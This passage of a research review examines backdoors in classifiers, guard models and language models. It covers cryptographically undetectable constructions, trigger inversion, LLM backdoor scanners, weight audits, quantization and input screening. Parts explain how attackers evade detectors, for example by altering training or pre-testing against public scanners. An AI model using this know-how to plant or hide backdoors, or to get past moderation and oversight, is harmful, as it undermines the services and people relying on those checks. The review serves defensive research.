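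Fine-tuning may not help the buyer either. The signature check always fails on ordinary data, so in most versions of the backdoor its weights receive no training signal. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that someone can convert any neural network into an equivalent one, of similar size and one layer deeper, that standard training by gradient descent doesn't change at all. A buyer would probably find such a network suspicious, because fine-tuning would have no effect on its normal behaviour.

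### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result covers a specific way of training a classifier, called random Fourier features. The trainer picks many lists of random numbers and uses each list r, with a random offset b, to turn the input x into one feature:

φ(x) = cos(2π(r · x + b))

These random numbers stay fixed. The trainer then learns a weight for each feature from the training data, adds up the weighted features, and uses the sign of the total as the decision.

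The attacker follows this procedure with the client's own data and changes only how the random numbers are drawn. They draw each r from a distribution that depends on a secret key k, so that r · k is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the angle in each cosine by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn. The full turns change nothing, but the half turn reverses the feature's sign, so a feature of 0.8 becomes about −0.8. Since every feature changes sign, the total does too, which reverses the decision for any input whose total isn't almost exactly zero.

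A tester who has all the weights can see the doctored numbers. An honest trainer would draw these numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve, in every direction. The attacker's numbers also look normally distributed from almost every direction, but along the direction of k they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, hence the distribution's nickname, "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows k can see the layers immediately, but a tester who doesn't would have to search an enormous number of directions in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions.

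The proof assumes that no efficient method can distinguish the pancakes from normal random numbers. This task is a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the shortest distance between two points. Cryptographers use the same kind of problem to design encryption that should resist quantum computers. The rest of the training follows the standard procedure, so an efficient test that recognised the backdoored classifier would also distinguish the pancakes from normal random numbers, contradicting the assumption.

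A client could supply the data and require both a particular training program and a mathematical proof that the contractor ran it correctly, and still receive a backdoored model, because the contractor could tamper with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this. The client can supply the random numbers, the contractor can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as one server is honest. Proving that the training ran correctly takes far more computing than the training itself. Such a proof also doesn't help a client who hired the contractor for its expertise and can't say what the correct procedure would be.

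This backdoor is much easier to steal than the signature version. Anyone who has an original input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to recover k, then use it on any other input. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

They also built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof that this backdoor is undetectable rests on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a faint pattern affecting only a few of many variables.

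Both results are a problem for certifying that a model has no adversarial examples. If a training method guarantees that there are none, and an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, the backdoored model would look exactly like a certified one. Yet a small change to any input could reverse its answer, so no efficient inspection of the finished model could justify the certificate.

### Do the results extend to the models that services use?

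The black-box theorem applies to any classifier. It is most relevant to services that never see the weights, such as a bank that buys its identity check from a vendor. The bank can test the vendor's model as much as it likes without learning whether it has a signature backdoor.

The white-box theorem is much narrower. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. BERT and the usual face-recognition networks have many trained layers, and no simple formula describes what their weights should look like without a backdoor. It's therefore hard even to state what a backdoored copy must be indistinguishable from.

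One way around this is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code doesn't reveal how. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses a strong form of it to extend white-box undetectability to neural networks in general. The method converts the network into a circuit of simple logical operations, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this kind of obfuscation as still impractical. The resulting model would also look suspicious to a platform that expected an ordinary BERT file, unless honest suppliers obfuscated their models too.

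Several papers from 2026 try to avoid obfuscation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* claims a guarantee for pre-trained classifiers with many layers, but the guarantee is relative to a chosen distribution of clean reference models and holds only in the limit as the layers get wider. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* applies cryptographic ideas to convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for image networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* aims for a stronger guarantee, under which even a tester with unlimited computing power couldn't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. If that guarantee holds up, the attack would no longer depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to solve.

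These papers weaken the argument that undetectable backdoors are limited to toy models. They don't yet justify assuming that a contractor could deliver an ordinary moderation model with a backdoor that someone who has the weights provably can't detect. Each guarantee is relevant to a service only to the extent that its supplier's honest training fits the paper's definition of a clean model, which the service would have to check.

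In all of these constructions, the attacker controls the training or the finished weights, not just some of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably fail their strict test, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces inside the model. So a company that buys a trained model has much more reason to worry about these theorems than one that trains its own model on bought data.

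### Would an exact trigger survive a camera or recompression?

The proofs treat the input as a list of exact digital values, but a camera, microphone or upload system changes those values before the model receives them. The rest of this subsection is inferred from how the constructions work, not from measurements.

Signatures are commonly 512 bits long, and every bit has to be correct. If processing leaves each bit intact 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the whole signature survives about 60% of the time. At 99% per bit, that falls to 0.6%. Ordinary recompression of a photo can scramble the least significant bits almost completely, so a signature hidden there would almost certainly be destroyed.

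Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that damaged data can still be read, would make the trigger less fragile, but the attacker would have to change more of the input. Recompression also changes the message that the signature has to match. The attacker would therefore need to sign something more stable than the exact pixels, such as a coarse summary of the picture, and the backdoored model would have to compute the same summary after processing.

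A live camera makes this harder still, because a person can't control the exact pixel values their face produces, and the alignment step then alters the image further. An injection attack bypasses the camera, but its image may still go through alignment. Microphones and phone lines cause similar problems for a voice trigger. The physical triggers in the previous section, such as the attacker's own face, work because they don't depend on exact values, but they have no comparable proof of undetectability.

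The random-feature backdoor would withstand some kinds of damage better. Adding k reverses the answer for any input, including a noisy one, so random noise does no harm unless it would also change the answer for a clean input. But k must reach the classifier at almost exactly the right strength. If k changes 100 input values, it typically shifts a feature by about 20 turns. A 3% loss of contrast would then remove about 0.6 of a turn, enough to disrupt the half turn the backdoor needs.

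Text is the easiest medium for an exact trigger, since a post can reach the classifier unchanged. But short posts have little room for 512 bits unless they contain a long string of gibberish, and cleaning up unusual characters or spacing could break the signature. A guard model for an AI system seems more vulnerable, because prompts can be long and there may be no human reader to notice strange text.

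### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares defences that neutralise a backdoor, whether or not anyone can detect it, to handwashing. People wash their hands without first checking for germs, because washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none. The paper credits the comparison to Or Zamir.

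The 2022 paper already included one such defence, called smoothing. Instead of using the model's score for x, the service adds random noise to x many times and averages the scores. Let σ be the size of the noise, d the number of input values, and L the most that the correct score can change per unit of distance. For scores between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues proved two bounds:

- the smoothed scores of two inputs differ by at most (e√2/σ) × the distance between them
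- smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error

The bound on differences holds for any model, even a malicious one, but the bound on error assumes that the correct score changes gradually and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. Real photos aren't spread evenly, so the error bound may not apply to them, though a service can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly.

The guarantee is weak for images. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the correct score is −1 for some image and 1 for another. Two images can be at most √d apart, so L must be at least 2/√d, and the bound on the added error is at least 4σ. Keeping that bound to 0.1 requires σ to be at most 0.025. The two formulas then allow the score to change by 0.6 when a single pixel changes by one of its 255 brightness steps. When a dozen pixels change by one step each, the permitted change is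 more than 2, which is the whole range of scores. Smoothing may work far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Smoothing also fails against an attack that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe. It averages the model's outputs over inputs close to x, so an attacker targeting one x can make the model wrong for that whole neighbourhood. The average is then wrong too, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

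Their own method queries the model far away from the suspicious input. Suppose the correct score is a linear function that equals 1.0 at the input x* and rises by 0.2 for each unit of distance along some line. The backdoored model gives x* a score of −5, but the defender never uses that score. They query the model at two random points on the line, 8 and 10 units away, and get 2.6 and 3.0. A straight line through those points gives the correct score of 1.0 at x*.

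The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random ordinary input. The attacker had to keep the model accurate on most ordinary inputs, so both scores are probably good. Repeating the process with new points and taking the median removes the occasional bad result. The method works regardless of what the trigger is or how well the attacker hid it.

This method magnifies small errors in the model's scores. If the scores at the two points were 2.7 and 2.9, each off by only 0.1, the line would give 1.9 at x*, an error of 0.9. The errors grow more as the number of input values rises, which explains the strict accuracy requirements in the table. All four results assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known set of possible inputs.

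| Correct labels are close to | What the defender gets | What the defender needs | Accuracy required of the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "τ-heavy" function of yes-or-no features | A complete clean model | Queries and trusted labelled examples | Mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² |
| A linear function of n numbers | A score for one input, within δ | Queries only | Within δ/(20n) on most inputs |
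| A linear function plus honest random noise | A score for one input, within about δ/n^(1/10) and with no systematic bias | Queries and trusted labelled examples | Within about δ/n on most inputs |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | A score for one input, within δ | Queries only | Within about δ/(nd²)^d on most inputs |

Any function of yes-or-no features is a weighted sum of patterns, each of which depends on whether the number of certain features present is odd or even. The function is τ-heavy if every pattern's weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, then replaces the model's weights with new ones estimated from trusted data. Because the model has to be accurate, the attacker can't add or remove a pattern without failing the accuracy check. The final model is therefore practically the same whether or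 not the original had a backdoor.

Current moderation models are far from meeting these requirements. A decision tree that reaches its answer in at most six yes-or-no questions has τ of at least 1/32. For a yes-or-no classifier, the error rate can be at most (τ/12)², which is about seven mistakes per million inputs when τ is 1/32. For a linear function of 512 numbers, a final score within 0.1 requires the suspect model to be accurate to about 0.00001 on most inputs. Human moderators don't agree with each other nearly enough to produce labels that accurate, even if the right answer were a simple function of the words.

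Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that a defender who can only query the model must make some such assumption. A method that worked for every possible distribution of inputs could, in general, be no more efficient than training a new model from scratch. If the correct labels follow no pattern, querying one input reveals nothing about another. The researchers present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real systems, which seems fair.

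### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a triggered input. With the signature backdoor, for example, nobody can find a trigger by searching, but once someone submits one, changing any bit of the signature makes the model return to its normal answer, and a service could notice this.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned this into a formal game:

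1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f from some class of models.
2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

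The defender can read the whole model but knows the attacker's general strategy only from these rules. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

If computing time doesn't matter, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, D, which measures how flexible the class is. D is the largest number of inputs for which every possible combination of yes-or-no answers is produced by some model in the class. Defence is reliable if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/D.

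The winning method uses the suspect model to label a batch of random inputs, then trains a new model on them. The batch is small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs whose labels the attacker changed. The new model then predicts the label of the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh batches and rejects the input if most of the new models' predictions differ from the suspect model's.

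For a linear classifier with 512 yes-or-no features, D is 513. If the backdoor changes the answer for one ordinary input in a million, each batch can have about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees the defender a success rate of about 99%. If it changes the answer for one in 10,000, each batch can have only about 2,000 inputs, and the guaranteed success rate is no better than chance. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to defend against in this game, although it's harder to find by testing.

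The general method takes an impractically long time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders with limited computing time. They proved that if a class of models is efficiently learnable from examples under any distribution of inputs, it is also efficiently defendable for small enough ε. They also considered the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size, which includes obfuscated programs. If one-way functions exist and strong obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender for this class can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the backdoor changes the answer for only one input. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, so under the same assumptions no defence can work efficiently for every possible network. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the construction in the proof, but a malicious contractor could use other methods.

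Decision trees reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, a defender can catch a backdoor trigger by counting the questions used to classify an input and rejecting the input if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching one that is 20 or more questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many questions to single them out, so the trigger almost always ends up unusually deep. The check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no training data. It relies on seeing how the model reached its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope that similar methods exist for other models. They also give an example of a backdoored logical formula in which every step receives only common inputs, so looking for rare activity inside a model won't always be enough.

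The random choice of trigger is the assumption that matters most for a real service. Without it, an attacker could start with a model that has an odd exception and call the version without the exception the "backdoored" one, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. The assumption fits some authentication attacks fairly well. Zehavi and colleagues' backdoors, for instance, respond to a particular person's face, which that person can't choose to suit the model. The assumption fits moderation badly, because an attacker can choose a phrase or pattern that ordinary users never produce. The voting method might then fail, since models trained on ordinary posts can't reliably classify such an input.

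## Can a service find a backdoor before it deploys a model?

A service can often find a backdoor before deployment if the trigger is short and the attacker made little effort to hide the backdoor. No efficient test, however, would find the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs. To search for a backdoor, the service usually needs the model's weights or at least its exact scores, a small set of clean examples, and some idea of what the attacker wanted.

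### Searching for the smallest change

Many later detectors build on Neural Cleanse, a method for finding backdoors in image classifiers that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It uses trigger inversion, a search for an input change that forces the model to one answer. Making a road-sign classifier label photos of every other sign "speed limit" takes a large change if the classifier has no backdoor, but a change the size of a sticker may be enough if it has one.

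The search goes like this:

1. Pick one label, t, and collect clean images that belong to other labels.
2. Add the same change, v, to all the images and measure how far the model is from answering t.
3. Use the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss, to adjust v so that more images receive the label t while v stays small.
4. Repeat until v works on nearly every image, and record its size.
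5. Do the same for every other label and compare the sizes.

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, use a search that they describe as equivalent to the one in Neural Cleanse. It looks for the v that minimises

average loss of f(x + v) for label t + λ|v|

Here |v| is the total size of the change, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes.

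The last step is a test for outliers. Neural Cleanse takes the median size over all labels, then the median distance of the sizes from that median (the median absolute deviation, or MAD), and computes

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to any input. It then computes an anomaly index for the label, which is the distance between the size of that change and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD). It flags a label if the index is above 2 and the size is below the median. Suppose a model has ten labels, and the smallest changes have sizes 9, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the first label has an index of 4.8. No other label has an index above 1.3. The label with size 9 is probably the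 attacker's target, and the change found for it should resemble the trigger.

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, reported a version of the search that took less computation and worked better for defence. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a search for a change in the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels, so the defender doesn't have to assume that the trigger is a patch. This search still looks for a target class, however, and some models in this report don't have suitable classes.

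### Two labels, or none

The outlier test cannot work on a moderation model whose only outputs are "harmful" and "harmless". With two sizes, the median is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the anomaly index is always 0.67, whether the sizes are 99 and 100 or 1 and 100.

The defender could instead use a fixed limit, flagging any model for which a very small change flips nearly every input. But some small changes, such as adding a couple of insults to a harmless tweet, are also very effective on moderation models without backdoors.

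The detector in *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers* needs the model's weights and 50 clean texts per label, and it raised false alarms. Because words can't be changed gradually as pixels can, it uses gradients to estimate which word swaps would do most to change the label, then tests the best candidates. It looks only for triggers of one or two words, because longer ones would often change a text's label simply by changing its meaning.

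It found 52 of 53 backdoored models. The published precision of 0.946 implies that it also flagged three of the 11 clean ones, presumably the three trained on offensive tweets. That is a false positive rate of 27%. Precision is still high mainly because the test included about five backdoored models for every clean one.

One backdoored toxicity model had a suspicion score of 1.04, just above the alarm level of 1, but the clean models trained on the same tweets also scored above 1, so the score couldn't separate them. A person can easily tell them apart by reading the words the search recovered, which included all five of the attacker's meaningless trigger words for the backdoored model and were insults for the clean ones.

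Knowing which way a backdoor would flip the label also helps. In the clean toxicity models, the best phrases for turning offensive tweets "inoffensive" worked only about 40% of the time. A platform worried about abuse getting through could therefore search in that direction alone and investigate any short phrase that works nearly every time. The same method would not reveal a censor's backdoor, whose target is "harmful", because many ordinary insults also produce that label and the trigger would not stand out among them.

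Face and voice verifiers return an embedding, so a defender has no list of labels to go through. The defender could treat each enrolled customer as a label and search for a small change that makes strangers match that customer, but this takes one search per customer and doesn't cover people who enrol later. Searching for a change that raises the similarity to many customers at once would be a more natural way to look for universal impersonation.

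Even that search might miss the master-key attack, in which the trigger is the attacker's own face. Turning other people's faces into that face takes a large change, and the method looks for small ones. If the backdoor is in a trained comparison step that answers "match" or "no match", the defender is also back to two labels. (These limits follow from how the search works. The studies above didn't test verifiers.)

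### Glasses, hats and false moustaches

Trigger inversion often produces a blotchy pattern that nobody could wear. To find which real object would set off a backdoor in face recognition, Raj and colleagues added a second stage. The defender collects pictures of accessories and pastes each one onto clean photos at the position and size where it best resembles the pattern. The defender then ranks the accessories by how often they fool the network.

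The researchers trained 50 backdoored networks, each triggered by a different accessory. The accessories were sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and false moustaches in various colours. The defender's collection contained similar objects but not the same ones. In another test, the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection. In a third, the trigger was two accessories worn together.

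An accessory of the right kind and colour was among the top five candidates this often:

| Test | Two-stage search | Trying every object in many positions |
|---|---|---|
| One accessory | 74% | 56% |
| One accessory, larger collection | 68% | 38% |
| Two accessories together | 20% | 0% |

The method found working triggers more often than it found the attacker's exact trigger. For the two-accessory triggers, 80% of the combinations it recovered fooled the network more than 80% of the time, often with a slightly different colour from the original. Finding either kind of trigger would give the owner reason not to use the network.

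Deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all was harder. Raj and colleagues tested ten clean and ten backdoored networks and reported a true positive rate of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.5. Ten backdoored networks can't give a rate of 0.94 in a single run, so the figure is probably an average. They suggest that the false alarms reveal accidental backdoors, meaning accessories that fool a network even though nobody planted a backdoor.

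A buyer couldn't reject every network that fails this test. Suppose that 10 networks in 1,000 have a planted backdoor. The test would flag about nine of them along with 495 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would point to an attack. The list of accessories is still useful, because a vendor should want to fix a network that a red hat can fool, whether or not someone planted the flaw.

The experiments used networks that choose from a fixed list of identities, so they don't show that the method works on a bank's verifier. The defender also has to think of the right kind of object in advance, and a collection of hats and glasses wouldn't include makeup, a facial expression or flickering light.

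### Backdoors that differ from the benchmark

Detectors usually perform better in published tests than they would against an attacker trying to evade them. Yan and colleagues tested DBS and PICCOLO, which use trigger inversion, and a meta classifier, which is a model that classifies other models. Its developer trains many clean and backdoored models, computes simple statistics of each layer's weights (such as the average and the maximum), and trains the meta classifier to tell the two groups apart.

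All three detectors did fairly well on 140 film-review classifiers from TrojAI, a long-running US competition in backdoor detection, catching between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models. PICCOLO wrongly flagged 4% of the clean models, DBS flagged 17%, and the meta classifier flagged none.

Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored models, some with the usual settings, some with gentler training on the poisoned data, and others with much harder training. Gentler and harder training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. The table shows the share of backdoored hate-speech classifiers that each detector caught when the trigger was a sentence.

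| Network | Detector | Usual training | Gentler | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base | DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Electra-Base | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Electra-Base | Meta classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Meta classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |

The backdoors still worked at least 92% of the time, and clean accuracy was always 95% or 96%, so a buyer would have had no other warning. Results were similar for a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on film reviews. The meta classifier caught 77% of the backdoors in this model after the usual training, 17% after gentler training and 7% after harder training.

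The two changes hide a backdoor in different ways. After gentle training, the true trigger still has a fairly high loss, about 5.0 in one example compared with 0.6 after the usual training, so a search can reach the trigger without identifying it. After hard training, only the exact trigger works. The search moves step by step in whatever direction lowers the loss, but the loss barely changes until the search is already very close to the trigger.

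Hard training also changes the weights more than the training used for the meta classifier's examples, which explains many of that classifier's zeros. Yan and colleagues suggest adding such models to its training set but didn't test this. DBS still caught most simple rare-word triggers in the hate-speech models, however the models were trained.

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to escape it, could do much more than make these changes. A contractor who delivers a finished model can run the public detectors first and hand over a version that passes. A clean result from a well-known detector is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor planted by a contractor, but better evidence against a careless upload or an accidental shortcut.

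### Scanners for language models

Many newer moderation systems are language models that write their verdict as text. A service testing such a model has no short list of labels to go through, because the answer can be any sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ different seven-token answers.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking for the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence also learns to continue that sentence from its first word. BAIT's scanner adds each token in the vocabulary, in turn, to the end of 20 harmless prompts. After most tokens, the model continues differently for each prompt. If one token leads to the same continuation almost every time, the scanner has probably found the attacker's sentence.

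BAIT works without the weights, but it requires the probability of each possible next token, which many commercial services don't provide. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98 across 153 models and six kinds of attack, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. ROC-AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms a service would get at a given cut-off.

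In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft scanner for finding backdoors. It needs the model's files, but works without a clean copy of the model, extra training, or knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise their training data, especially poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and records what it writes under 510 different settings. Some of these outputs are likely to be poisoned examples with the trigger inside. It then picks out strings that keep recurring and places each one before a few ordinary questions to look for three signs:

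- the model processes the string almost separately from the question
- its next words become unusually predictable
- its answer differs a lot from the one it gives without the string

Finally, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

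Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of the six that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, but with so few tested, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 25%. In the missed cases, the scanner failed to isolate the trigger from the recorded text or didn't rank it among the top ten.

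Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of the same models. It detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoors in three model families, while their own scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. On a fourth family, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. The researchers were testing a competitor, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the results suggest that BAIT's 0.98 depends on the models in its own test.

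Another test raises doubts about the memorisation step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor whose trigger was a subject and a tone, not a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used one setting instead of 510 and didn't run the rest of the scanner, so it isn't a full trial. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers, and expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

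Both scanners would need changes to work on a guard model. BAIT looks for words that strongly predict the next words, but a guard's answer may be the single word "safe". If the guard writes its verdict in a standard form, even one without a backdoor will produce the same sequence after almost any prompt. Microsoft's scanner tests candidate triggers on ordinary questions, which a guard would call safe with or without the trigger. An adapted version would need to use harmful prompts and check whether the verdict changes. These are inferences from the two designs. The adaptation seems fairly easy, but its error rate is unknown. A BERT-style classifier doesn't generate text, so it can't leak its training examples by writing them out.

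### Reading the weights of an image moderator

In *TrojanMaxxing* (November 2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues backdoored three image-moderation models. The backdoors had success rates of 93% to 100%, and performance on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also tested two defences.

In the first, an AI agent audited each model by reading its weights. It could write programs to analyse the weights but couldn't run the model, and it had no clean copy, sample images or triggered images. It had to label each model "edited", "unedited" or "undetermined". The agent flagged every backdoored model and called every clean one unedited.

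Its working notes describe three kinds of evidence:

- A few layers had unusually large weights or simple added patterns, while the layers next to them looked smooth.
- Altered weights carried a signal from the image through parts of the network that are normally almost inactive.
- Weights near the output favoured particular answers, such as "safe", and suppressed competing ones.

Clean models can have unusually large weights too. When the agent found some, it checked whether they were normal for that type of network or formed a dedicated path to a single output. This gives the agent an advantage over the meta classifier, which receives only summary statistics and can't investigate an odd result.

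The study produced only seven altered models from five originals, and two of the seven read text in images rather than moderating content. Detecting all seven is compatible with an actual detection rate as low as about 59%. If the clean set consisted of the five originals, the actual false positive rate could be about 50%.

Nobody tried to hide the alterations from the auditor, either. They were direct edits to a small part of each model, which should stand out against untouched weights. Poisoned training can spread a backdoor over the whole network, and the study doesn't show whether the auditor would detect such a backdoor. For now, the audit is a promising extra check on a downloaded model, particularly because the buyer doesn't have to guess the trigger.

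The second defence was quantization, which rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits to store. This rounding might destroy a backdoor that depends on precise values. The researchers reduced the altered models to 8 bits and 4 bits per weight and tested them on 50 samples. They measured how often the trigger still worked and how often the altered model agreed with the original at the same precision.

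One altered version of ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model, kept its backdoor when quantized to either 8 or 4 bits. The trigger worked every time, and the model agreed with the original on at least 98% of clean inputs. Quantization broke other models. Another version of ShieldGemma 2 classified every image as safe at 4 bits, and both versions of QwenGuard gave malformed answers to nearly every input at 8 bits.

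Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or makes the model useless, but their results appear to include two exceptions. At 4 bits, one version of QwenGuard lost its backdoor and still agreed with the original 98% of the time. At 8 bits, the second version of ShieldGemma 2 had a 3% attack success rate and 89% agreement. But a buyer can't know in advance which precision will help, and the QwenGuard version that worked at 4 bits was useless at 8.

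Quantization may be more useful for detecting backdoors than for removing them. The unaltered models kept working at both precisions, so a downloaded model is suspicious if it stops working when quantized but its official version doesn't. The ShieldGemma 2 version that kept its backdoor would pass this test, though, so passing wouldn't show that a model has no backdoor.

### Which methods hold up on a safety classifier?

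The most useful recent evidence comes from work on chat models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models. In a July 2026 review on the forum LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. A language model has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt asks for it, and a scan for any unusual response would report them all.

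This problem is serious for a general chatbot but much smaller for a moderation model. The platform knows that most attackers would want the model to classify harmful posts as harmless, and it has plenty of harmful posts to test with.

The simplest method in the review was to add individual tokens to harmful prompts and record which ones made the model stop refusing. In most of the backdoored models, the planted token was among the most effective. Kurita and colleagues got a similar result with toxicity classifiers in 2020. The method requires only queries, so a bank or platform could try it on a vendor's model if the vendor allows enough of them.

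Searching for a backdoor's trigger by brute force is practical if the trigger is one word, but quickly becomes impractical for longer triggers. Testing 30,000 tokens on 50 harmful posts takes 1.5 million classifications, or 25 minutes at 1,000 per second. Testing every ordered pair of those tokens on the same posts would take about 1.4 years at that speed.

In the chat models, many other tokens also worked, and in one model the planted token ranked only in the middle. The poisoned training had apparently made these models easier to manipulate in general. This vulnerability makes the trigger harder to identify but gives a buyer another warning sign. A moderation model that dozens of unrelated words can fool is unfit for use even if nobody planted a backdoor in it.

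Two gradient-based searches found strings that made the models stop refusing, but never found the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Trigger inversion on a guard model could fail in the same way as the first two searches. A company might find and fix a phrase that gets harmful text through, while the planted trigger still works.

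The review says little about classifiers directly. It mentions a model that learned to call code "safe" when a trigger was present, and the same trigger made it call other kinds of text safe too. If guard models behave the same way, a tester doesn't have to guess which forbidden content the attacker cares about, because any harmful text might reveal the trigger. Hughes and colleagues describe the backdoors they tested as naive and expect a defence that fails on them to fail on better ones.

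Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers with no fixed wording, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Even though they knew what the backdoor did and could examine the model's internals, their methods recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. In moderation, a similar backdoor would respond to a subject or a writing style, and a scan of individual words would be unlikely to find it.

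## Can triggered inputs be stopped, or the backdoor removed, once a model is in use?

A service that runs a backdoored model can screen each input for a trigger, or it can repair the model so that the trigger stops working. Screening leaves the backdoor in place, so it has to work on every input for as long as the model is in use. Repair changes the model once, but the service usually can't check whether it worked, because it has no trigger to test with. Both can work well, but they are much less effective against an attacker who planned for them.

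### Odd words and blended pictures

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed deleting out-of-place words from a text before the classifier processes it. Their method computes the text's perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts it), first for the whole text, p₀, and then without word i, pᵢ. The word's suspicion score is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Suppose a comment has a perplexity of 300. Removing one odd word lowers it to 90, but removing any other word leaves it above 280. The odd word scores 210 and the others score less than 20, so a threshold of 100 deletes only the odd word. In practice, the service sets the threshold as low as it can without losing accuracy on clean texts.

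Qi and colleagues tested this on BERT models trained to recognise offensive tweets. Without the screen, triggers made of rare words, moderately common words or an added sentence all worked 100% of the time. The screen cut this to 53% for rare words, 23% for moderately common words and 59% for an added sentence, and it lowered accuracy on clean tweets by at most 1.3 percentage points. On film reviews, the attack always succeeded when the screen missed the trigger word, and 18% of the time when the screen deleted it.

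ONION relies on the attacker having inserted words that don't fit the text. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) attributes ONION's weak results against grammatical triggers to this reliance. A language model also assigns low probability to slang and misspelt insults, so ONION might delete the abuse itself and leave a comment that looks harmless. The small loss of accuracy on tweets suggests that this is rare.

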